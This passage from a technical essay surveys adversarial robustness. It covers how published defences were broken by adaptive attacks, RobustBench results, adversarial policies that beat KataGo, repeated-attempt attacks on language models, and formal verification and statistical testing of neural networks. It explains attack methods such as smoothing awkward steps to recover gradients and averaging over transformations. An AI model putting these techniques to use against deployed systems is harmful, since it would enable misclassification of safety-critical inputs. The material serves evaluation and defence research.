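*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes three rounds of re-evaluation. In the first, Carlini and Wagner tested ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples and evaded all of them. In 2018, "Obfuscated Gradients" examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making slopes useless to the attacker, and adaptive attacks at least partly defeated all seven. Tramèr and colleagues then examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one.

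That makes 30 out of 32. It is not an estimate of how many published defences fail, because Tramèr's group picked defences that illustrated different ideas, and did not sample at random. Still, all thirteen had passed peer review, and their developers had released the code or supplied it on request. In all but one case, the developers also acknowledged that the new attacks worked. (The remaining group did not reply.)

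One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, shows how a defence can look stronger than it is. In each layer of the network, it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the output jumps and an attacker can no longer use the slopes to work out how to change the image. The failing images still exist, and an attack that doesn't need accurate slopes can find them.

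Developers tested almost no defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third in 2018, and nearly all by 2020. But many reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr's group needed no new techniques, and its attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried. The group concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

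Its findings, together with some simple logic, suggest several signs that an evaluation has overstated robustness:

- The attack leaves out part of the system, such as a step that cleans up the image before classification.
- The system contains a random step or one without usable slopes, and the testers used only ordinary slope-based attacks. They could have replaced the awkward step with a smooth approximation when calculating slopes, or averaged the slopes over many random runs.
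- The attack maximises a quantity that can be high even when the answer is correct, so that a perfect search might still not cause an error.
- Robust accuracy keeps falling when the attack gets more steps or more random starting points.
- An attacker who sees only the model's outputs does better than one who also sees its parameters. The second can copy the first, so the white-box attack must be faulty.
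- Robust accuracy stays high for an enormous perturbation set. If every pixel may change by half the brightness range, the attacker can turn all images into the same plain grey. A model without randomness then gives them all one answer, and on a test with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time.

### RobustBench in 2026

Croce and colleagues are more optimistic about automation, arguing that a fixed set of attacks can usually measure robustness accurately if the leaderboard restricts which models may enter. Their leaderboard, RobustBench, uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, some of which need the model's slopes while others need only its outputs. RobustBench generally excludes models that have zero slopes, behave randomly, or run an optimisation procedure on each input, because these features often hinder the attack without making the model much more robust.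 It also publishes lower scores when outside researchers find a better attack.

The CIFAR-10 scores below are from April 2026 and the ImageNet scores from May 2026. The ImageNet rows cover only the models that RobustBench distributes, and the full leaderboard lists a few more.

| Data and largest change per pixel | Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leading model (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
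| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Madry and colleagues' model (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Leading model (2023) | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, adversarial training (2020) | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0% |

An attacker can therefore make the best CIFAR-10 model fail on at least 26% of images. The best ImageNet model fails on at least 40%, with the attacker allowed to change each pixel only half as much. Both rates are far above what a safety engineer would accept from a component under attack.

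Robustness has improved since 2018, but the improvement has taken a lot of extra training. The leading CIFAR-10 model trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. Its accuracy on unaltered images is only about one percentage point below the ordinary model's, whereas the adversarially trained ResNet-50 loses more than twelve points on ImageNet. None of the leaderboard's 99 CIFAR-10 entries in this category is dated after 2024. Either robustness has stopped improving much or researchers have stopped submitting their models, and we can't tell which from the leaderboard alone.

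The top entries also show how easily a fixed set of attacks can give a misleading failure rate. Three entries added a new component to a model already on the leaderboard.

| Original model's robust accuracy | With the added component, under AutoAttack | With the added component, under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

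Each time, the component appeared to help when the model was tested with AutoAttack, but the model was less robust than the original when tested with an attack adapted to the component. In the last row, the better attack used adversarial examples made for the original model. The last two columns differ by about 2 to 7 percentage points, well above the sampling error of 0.9, so a small lead on the leaderboard is weak evidence that a new method works.

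### KataGo and the opponents trained to beat it

A far more capable system might be harder to attack than the classifiers on RobustBench, which make plenty of ordinary mistakes. Go offers a good test of this. Players take turns placing stones on a board and can capture a group by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays much better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, so it has always faced an opponent.

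Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo. This attacker had to win by legal moves and could not falsify the board position KataGo received. During training it could run KataGo's network on any position, but it could not see the network's parameters.

The new program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo set to examine 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above human level. Training the program took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move,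 which can take over an hour.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited this weakness before. After learning the strategy from the game records, one of the researchers, a Go expert, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions of this kind. The original attacking program then won none of 50 games against a retrained network that examined only 32 positions per move. By the 3/n rule, that supports an upper limit of about 6% on the failure rate per game against that opponent. But after Wang's team trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same network, even when the network examined 4,096 positions per move.

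Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was the developer's retraining of KataGo. The second alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. They trained new attackers against each defence.

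| Network under attack | Positions examined per move | Share of games lost |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before retraining | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, retrained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, retrained further | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

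*Beyond the Board* reports that the opponent of the December 2023 network won only 27% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. So retraining and deeper search both made the attack harder, but neither stopped it. Most of the successful opponents used variations of the same ring. The variations look similar to human players, who can defend against them equally easily, but a network that had learned to handle one often lost to the next. Another opponent used an unrelated trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and it beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 positions per move.

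Some findings are encouraging. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and they suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In their nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. One new opponent beat the final network in 81% of games at 512 positions per move but in 4% at 4,096. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. KataGo's training has continued since May 2024, so these figures may not apply to the current network.

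### The effect of repeated attempts

An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model fails once per 10,000 attempts, an attacker's chance of at least one success is 1% after 100 attempts, about 10% after 1,000, 63% after 10,000 (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), and 95% after 30,000. If a program can make 10,000 attempts overnight, keeping the attacker's chance below 1% over those attempts is demanding, because the failure rate would have to be about one in a million per attempt.

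Real attempts are seldom independent. A classifier without randomness always gives the same answer for the same image, so repeating a failed attempt achieves nothing. Success may also depend on the target. Suppose attempts never succeed against half of the targets and succeed against the other half twice in 10,000 tries on average. The average success rate is still one in 10,000, but after 10,000 attempts per target the attacker has succeeded against only 43% of targets. An attacker who learns from each attempt, however, may do much better than the formula predicts. It is safest to measure success at the number of attempts that the threat model allows.

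Language models often choose their words partly at random, so repeating an identical request can count as a new attempt. Some developers therefore publish failure rates for different numbers of attempts. Suppose a model fails for 1% of test requests after one attempt and for 20% after 100. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of causing a failure, the second figure would be 63%, so some requests must be much harder to exploit than others. For a service that lets users try 100 times, the relevant failure rate is 20% per request. Limiting the number of attempts would lower that risk without changing the model.

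### Tiny changes and real attackers

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues objected that real attackers do not use tiny pixel changes. A vandal who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or take it down. A spammer who wants to get a picture past a filter can draw a new one, which need not resemble any earlier picture. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", also prefers a broader definition that covers any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it involves a small change.

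Experiments with physical objects answer part of the objection. An attacker who alters an object cannot control each pixel exactly, because the image varies with distance, angle and light. The attacker can allow for this by averaging the slopes over many random transformations of the image, a method that Tramèr and colleagues trace to Athalye and colleagues. Athalye's team used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles. Adversarial examples can therefore work as physical objects. But the pattern on the shell was visible, and the experiment does not show that an attacker would go to such trouble when simpler methods work.

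The usual reply is that small perturbation sets are the easiest case, because a model that fails on a small set also fails on any larger set containing it. Goodfellow and Papernot describe these small sets as somewhat arbitrary and conservative. Researchers use them because people agree that every image in a small enough set belongs to the same class, whereas the full range of images a model should handle is larger and has no simple description.

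That reply is sound for an attacker who controls the whole image file. It is weaker for someone who can only put a sticker on a road sign, because her perturbation set doesn't include small changes to every pixel. Success on the easy case also doesn't carry over to harder ones. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained models classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, but a developer who expects fog still needs to test the model on foggy images.

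## Proving that no input in a stated set fails

An attack can fail to find an adversarial example even when one exists. For some networks, researchers have proved that no input in a stated set causes a failure. These proofs are the strongest argument against the claim that adversarial examples limit us to probabilistic guarantees, because they establish worst-case guarantees by calculation instead of testing.

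A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set S of inputs and a requirement on the output, and searches for a proof that the network meets the requirement on every input in S.

### Interval bounds on a small network

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into 0:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.3

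It answers "A" if the score s is positive and "B" otherwise. For the input (0.5, 0.4), h₁ is 0.9 and h₂ is 0.1, so the score is 0.5 and the answer is A.

Now let an attacker change each input by up to 0.1. Interval bound propagation works out the lowest and highest value that each quantity could take, one layer at a time:

1. x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.7 and 1.1. The difference x₁ − x₂ is lowest at 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and highest at 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.
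3. After the ReLUs, h₁ lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and h₂ between 0 and 0.3.
4. The score is at least 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.1 and at most 1.1 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.8.

The score is positive throughout, so no permitted change can turn the answer into B. This proof covers infinitely many inputs and takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

If the attacker may change each input by 0.2, the same steps put the score between −0.3 and 1.0. This range includes negative scores, so it doesn't prove that the network is safe. For the score to reach −0.3, x₁ would have to be 0.3 in the first hidden unit and 0.7 in the second at the same time. That is impossible because both units take the same x₁ as input, but interval bounds ignore this. The lowest score the attacker can actually produce is 0.1, so the network is safe, but interval bounds can't prove it. In this example, they can prove robustness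 only for changes below 0.125, half the true limit of 0.25. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calls such methods conservative, because they either certify that an input is robust or give no result, and may give no result even when the input is robust.

In a deep network this slack builds up from layer to layer. Developers can reduce it with certified training, which penalises a network during training if its bounds are too wide to prove the right answer. Verifiers can also use tighter bounds. In the example, when x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.3 and 0.5, h₂ is never above the straight line 0.625(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1875, which joins the ReLU's values at the two ends. Putting this line into the score gives

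s ≥ 0.375x₁ + 1.625x₂ − 0.4875 ≥ −0.05.

Much of x₁'s effect now cancels, as it should, and the lower bound improves from −0.3 to −0.05, which is still slightly too low for a proof.

### Splitting the problem into cases

Exact verification closes the gap by treating the two halves of a ReLU separately. With changes of up to 0.2, the first hidden unit is always on, so it behaves as a plain weighted sum. Only the second can be either on or off:

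- If it is on, s = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.3 = 2x₂ − 0.3, which is at least 0.1.
- If it is off, s = x₁ + x₂ − 0.3, which is at least 0.2.

Both cases give a positive score, which completes the proof. If the attacker may change each input by 0.3, the first case allows a score of −0.1, and the verifier can return an input that produces it, such as (0.5, 0.1). Given enough time, an exact method always ends with a proof or a counterexample.

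Checking every case can take too long, because k hidden units that can each be on or off give up to 2ᵏ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoids checking most of them. Its name combines ReLU with simplex, a standard algorithm for problems with limits on weighted sums. Reluplex temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU rule at some units, corrects those units one by one, and splits into cases only on the units that keep needing correction.

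Its successors mostly use branch and bound. The verifier first computes a quick bound for the whole set. If that bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits the set in two, computes a tighter bound for each part, and so on. It drops a part as soon as the bound proves that part safe, which can eliminate an enormous number of cases at once. Some verifiers split the range of an input instead of a hidden unit. In the example, cutting the range of x₁ into five equal pieces lets plain interval bounds prove robustness to changes of 0.2. Cutting every input into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes for a network with five inputs, which a computer can check, but 10⁷⁸⁴ boxes for a 784-pixel image of a digit, which is far too many.

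There is a theoretical reason not to expect any verifier to be fast on every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that turns logic puzzles into networks with a single hidden layer. Each network has an input that violates the requirement exactly when its puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every puzzle of this type quickly, which no known algorithm can do. Another set of problems rewrites networks so that they compute the same function with more units that can switch on and off. This makes them harder to verify, so the difficulty depends on how a network is built as well as on the function it computes.

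### The aircraft-collision networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, suits exact verification unusually well. The benchmark version consists of 45 networks with 300 hidden units each. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

The network has so few inputs that splitting their ranges is practical. Engineers can also specify its required behaviour without labelling examples. One requirement is that it must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. S is then a region of possible encounters, whereas for image classifiers it is usually the neighbourhood of one recorded input.

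The benchmark has ten requirements. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 problems. When Katz's group first attempted them, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds per problem, and three verifiers solved all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. A simple entrant that used linear bounds without splitting proved only 54 of the 139.

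Those 139 are a real exception to the thesis, because the guarantee holds for every encounter in the region, no matter how often each one occurs or who arranges it. The 47 counterexamples show why the proofs were worth attempting, though some may not be dangerous, since some of the requirements concern only how the network ranks its advisories.

The proofs cover only the network. They don't show that the aircraft's sensors report the right distance, that following the advice avoids a collision, or that ten requirements are enough. Some verifiers address part of this by analysing the network together with a model of the machine it controls. One benchmark tests whether networks that certify the safety of simple controllers are right over the entire permitted range of states, which have two to six dimensions. Three verifiers settled all 12 problems, proving six and refuting six.

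### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The competition's main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108. The field is growing. The year before, the competition had eight teams and 16 main benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

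Researchers propose the problems, often choosing sizes that verifiers can manage, and entrants vote on which ones belong in the main track, so a success rate of 94% does not mean that verifiers can handle 94% of the networks people use. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems let the attacker change only a single pixel. The two vision transformers have only about 70,000 parameters each and classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

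Training an image classifier specifically for verification can reduce its accuracy. Kaulen used the verifier α,β-CROWN to test six such classifiers on 10,000 images each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the verifier proved that the classifier answers correctly on every input in the perturbation set.

| Data and largest change per pixel | Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
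|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The unresolved images leave a range for each network. The network in the first row withstands every permitted change on between 66.04% and 72.62% of images, and the wide network does so on between 60.28% and 74.61%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is lower.

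The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at 8/255 classifies 93.68% of ordinary images correctly but has no comparable proof. Choosing the network in the third row instead would lower ordinary accuracy by more than 36 percentage points in return for certificates on 35% of images. That is a bad tradeoff if errors on ordinary images can also injure people.

Newer training methods also trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports the highest certified accuracy so far for ReLU networks in the settings it tested, but the method introduced in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) generally keeps higher clean accuracy. The latter paper notes that its method's gains require extra computing time in training or verification.

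It also describes Lipschitz methods as the clear leaders for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. These methods limit how fast a network's scores can change. If no class score can change by more than the distance an image moves, an image whose top score leads by 0.6 keeps its class for every change shorter than 0.3. Certifying an image then takes very little extra computation, but the restriction makes it harder to train an accurate network. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales this approach to ImageNet models with one to two billion parameters and reports improvements in certified accuracy of up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models at a Euclidean distance of 1.

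### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier g from any classifier f, without analysing the inside of f. For an image x, g returns the class that f most often assigns to copies of x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel.

Suppose there are two classes, and f answers A for a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half. Cohen and colleagues prove that g then answers A for every image within a Euclidean distance of

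R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

The proof looks for the f that would do most damage. An attacker moves x by a distance d in some direction, and the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. All we know about f is that it answers A for a share p of the original cloud. The share falls fastest if f has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, with all the B answers on the far side. That boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, the share of A answers is

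Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

which stays above one half until d reaches σΦ⁻¹(p). Since every other f loses fewer A answers, the radius is valid for all of them. When there are more than two classes, one can simply count every answer other than A as B.

If 99% of copies get the answer A, the radius is 2.33σ. The same number appeared earlier as a limit on how far the nearest failure can be from most noisy copies of an image. The two results are compatible because that limit applies to f, which may fail on inputs close to most of the copies, while the certificate applies to g, which returns f's most common answer, and f's correct answers outnumber those failures.

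### The largest radius that sampling can prove

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 new ones to calculate a lower limit for p, with a 0.1% chance of error. The best possible result is that all 100,000 copies get the same answer. That has a probability of p¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the lower limit is the p for which this equals 0.001:

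p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.999931
R = σΦ⁻¹(0.999931) ≈ 3.8σ

This is the 3/n rule again, with 6.9 in place of 3 because the confidence is 99.9% instead of 95%. The procedure would certify a radius of no more than 3.8σ even for a classifier that answered A for every image. Raising the radius to 4σ takes about 218,000 copies (Cohen and colleagues round this to 100,000), and 5σ takes about 24 million.

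Each certificate holds only with a stated confidence. At 99.9% confidence, up to ten of every 10,000 certificates could, on average, give too large a radius, with no indication of which ones. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their reported certified accuracy "approximate", though they find that correcting for these errors makes a negligible difference.

| Euclidean distance | Certified accuracy on ImageNet, 2019 | Accuracy of the same classifier on ordinary images |
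|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A distance of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel value over its whole range, or 1,000 values by eight brightness steps each. Certifying larger distances generally requires more noise, which also makes ordinary images harder to classify. These were the first competitive results on ImageNet, and later methods have improved on them. According to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), systems that include a diffusion model, a type of model trained to remove noise, still have the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet. The paper's own method runs 9 to 12 times faster but has lower certified accuracy.

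A deployed system also has to estimate g's vote by sampling, and it should decline to answer when the vote is close. The 2019 system declined on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies per image, and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker could move an image within its certified radius to a point where the vote is nearly even, which would make the system decline most of the time. Whether that is safe depends on what the system does when it declines.

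### Certificates and future inputs

Goodfellow and Papernot identified two limits on proofs about neighbourhoods. The first, mentioned earlier, is that the small sets researchers use are somewhat arbitrary. The second is that nobody can list every input around which a classifier should give a constant answer. A verifier can certify the neighbourhood of every image in a test set, but those proofs don't cover the new images a car's camera will capture.

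Certified accuracy on future inputs is therefore a statistical estimate. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports test sets of 10,000 images each for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. If a network's certified accuracy is 66.04% on 10,000 images, we can claim with 95% confidence that it fails on at most 34.7% of future images from the same distribution, whatever attack is used within the perturbation set. A test with known attacks cannot provide that upper limit. The claim still depends on the usual assumptions of a held-out test.

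By the 3/n rule, supporting a limit of one failure per billion images would still take 3 billion certified images in a row. At the 110 seconds that Cohen and colleagues needed for each ImageNet image, one graphics processor would take more than 10,000 years. (Other methods certify a failure rate over a whole distribution and are openly statistical from the start.)

Izza and Marques-Silva (2025), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that robustness cannot be certified. If inputs are real numbers, no classifier that gives more than one answer is robust everywhere. The answer has to change somewhere along a straight line between two inputs that get different answers, and at that point an arbitrarily small step can change it. They used a verifier to search five networks for pairs of nearly identical inputs that got different answers. It found pairs within 0.001 of each other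 for three networks and ran out of time on the other two.

The theorem shows that a classifier can't be robust at every point, but certificates around individual images are still valid. A boundary does no harm where no real input falls, such as in the gap between the two concentric spheres described earlier, or where the right answer is unclear. ACAS Xu's requirements avoid the problem by covering only regions where the forbidden answer is clearly wrong. For an image classifier, the harm depends on how often images from the operating distribution fall near a boundary.

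### Neighbourhoods that leave out the danger

A proof can also be correct about a set that doesn't contain the changes that matter. For example, one competition benchmark concerns small camera movements on indoor robots. Its perturbation sets include movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 degrees, far less than the vibration of a moving robot.

A certificate for one measure of distance gives only a weak guarantee under another. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) state in *Position* that a Euclidean radius R on inputs with n values guarantees safety only against changes of up to R/√n in every value. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, a Euclidean radius of 0.5 therefore covers changes of only a third of a brightness step per value, whereas the ImageNet attacks on RobustBench may change each value by up to four steps. Rotating or shifting an image can move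 it far outside either kind of set while barely changing how it looks.

One remedy is to define the set by what varies in the world. In one benchmark, a network generates a camera image of a car ahead from five numbers, including the car's distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier checks the two networks together, so the input is five numbers instead of thousands of pixels. The guarantee covers every image the first network can generate, so it is useful only if real camera images resemble them.

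Text raises a similar difficulty. Another benchmark represents each sentence by 30 numbers, and the task is to determine whether a small classifier gives the right answer throughout a box that contains several rewordings of a sentence. A proof that it does wouldn't cover rewordings whose numbers fall outside the box, or the much larger language model that produces the numbers.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

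Most proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round them. In common 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot store 100,000,001. Changing the order to 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add a network's terms in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different scores on two machines. If a proof shows that the score stays only slightly above zero, a real machine may still produce a negative score.

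This has caused trouble in the competition. Its earlier rules accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a requirement while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, an input must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still change with the details of the computation. A developer can reduce the risk by requiring a margin larger than any possible rounding error, or by using a verifier that accounts for rounding. PyRAT, which came third, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The proof should also cover the network as deployed, including any compression applied after training.

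Verifiers have bugs. Eight of the 13 entrants gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. The worst score, 955, came largely from a late bug that corrupted correct counterexamples. A bug like this would cause false alarms, but false proofs are more dangerous. SobolBox, for example, can report a requirement as proved based on sampled inputs, and its developer describes these results as unsound.

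One benchmark tests for false proofs by including hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks struggle to find. The organisers hope to eventually require verifiers to output proofs that an independent program can check. A safety assessor would have good reason to ask for such proofs too, since a small checker is easier to trust than a large verifier.

### Does a certificate make a model secure?

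Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and their main objection applies even if every proof is sound. When a system is in use, the correct class of an input is not available to it. A certificate therefore shows only that the answer stays the same for inputs near the one received, which may already be an adversarial example. A classifier that gives every input the same class could certify all of its answers, including the wrong ones.

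They also warn that an attacker who can see the certified radius knows where not to search, so they would show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They worry more broadly that the word "guarantee" will lead users to drop other protections, which they call "security theater". They acknowledge the view that partial protection is better than none, but expect the false confidence to outweigh the benefit.

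The best answer to the main objection is that distance is the same in both directions. If an attacker can move an image by at most ε, and the system certifies the image it receives to a radius larger than ε, then the original image lies inside that radius and the model would have given it the same answer. If that answer is wrong, the attack did not cause the error. Cullen and colleagues accept that an attacker with this limit cannot change a certified answer. The classifier that always gives the same answer is not a problem for certified accuracy either, because that measure counts only correct answers on labelled images.

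A certificate is useful when something outside the model keeps input changes within the certified limit, ε. For example, if a distance sensor has a known maximum error, a verifier can check the model on every reading within that error. The certificate doesn't cover a vandal with a can of paint, whose changes may exceed ε.

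## Estimating the probability of rare failures

Many networks are too large to verify, and under the 3/n rule, showing that a model meets a strict failure-rate target takes billions of failure-free trials. An evaluator who would accept a probabilistic guarantee can instead bias the sampling towards failures and then correct the estimate for that bias.

### The argument for probabilities

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) estimate the probability that a network fails and compare it with the acceptable risk for the application. Their example is a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train one that never errs, and a network large enough to be useful is probably too large to verify, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether to sell the car. A counterexample from a verifier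 is little help with that decision, because a verifier can find a counterexample whether the network fails on a tenth of inputs or a trillionth.

Robey and colleagues measured how much worst-case training reduces accuracy. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, ordinary training gave 94.4% accuracy on unaltered images and five kinds of adversarial training gave between 80% and 85%. The adversarially trained models made at least nine more errors per hundred unaltered images, and the failures this training is meant to prevent might never happen without an attacker.

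### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, which Kahn and Harris published in 1951 for estimating particle transmission, breaks a rare event into a chain of common ones. It needs a distribution of inputs and a score that rises as the model gets closer to failing. For a classifier, the score s can be the highest output for any wrong class minus the output for the right class, so that the model fails when s reaches zero. The adaptive version that Webb and colleagues use works as follows:

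1. Draw N inputs from the distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set a level L₁ that the top tenth of the inputs reach.
3. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors at random until there are N inputs again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below L₁. An acceptance rule called Metropolis–Hastings keeps likely inputs more common than unlikely ones. After enough steps, the copies resemble fresh draws from all the inputs above L₁.
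5. Set L₂ at the top tenth of the new scores, and repeat until the level reaches zero.

The probability of failure is then the product

Pr[s ≥ 0] = Pr[s ≥ L₁] × Pr[s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_(K−1)],

and the share of inputs that passed each level is an estimate of each factor. If the model never fails, the level never reaches zero. The testers therefore choose a minimum probability in advance, and report zero if the running product falls below it.

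Suppose there are twelve levels, the last of which is failure itself, and a tenth of the inputs tested at each level pass it. The estimated probability of failure is then 0.1¹² = 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. With 10,000 independent inputs at each level, the measured share that passes each level has a relative standard deviation of √(0.9/(0.1 × 10,000)) = 3%, and the product of the twelve shares has one of about √12 × 3% = 10%. Plain random testing would need about 93 trillion inputs to be as precise.

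The method uses few inputs per level but needs many more runs of the network, because every step in the fourth stage requires one. With 1,000 steps per copy, eleven rounds of moves take 110 million runs. Plain testing would still need nearly a million times as many. The real error will be somewhat larger than 10%, because copies of the same survivor remain alike unless they move far enough.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network came with 500 requirements, and exact verifiers had already shown that it violates 172 of them. Splitting found violations of all 172, whereas ten billion plain samples missed the eight rarest. Neither method found a violation of the other 328. A typical splitting run took three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. Splitting also worked on an image classifier with about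 two million parameters, where its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling for failures common enough for plain sampling to measure.

The estimates for rarer failures could not be checked against a known value. In one experiment the minimum probability was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which is too small to confirm by plain sampling.

### When the search misses a failure region

The 3/n rule holds no matter what the failing inputs look like. Multilevel splitting needs far fewer trials because it relies on rising scores to lead towards the failures, and its estimate can be badly wrong if they don't.

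Suppose a model has two failure regions, one with probability 10⁻¹² and the other with probability 10⁻⁹. The score rises gradually as inputs approach the first region, but stays low right up to the edge of the second. With 10,000 initial inputs, the chance that any lands in the second region is one in 100,000. The procedure soon discards the inputs around that region because their scores are low, and small steps from the remaining inputs cannot reach it. Nearly every run will give an estimate of about 10⁻¹², although the true failure rate is a thousand times higher.

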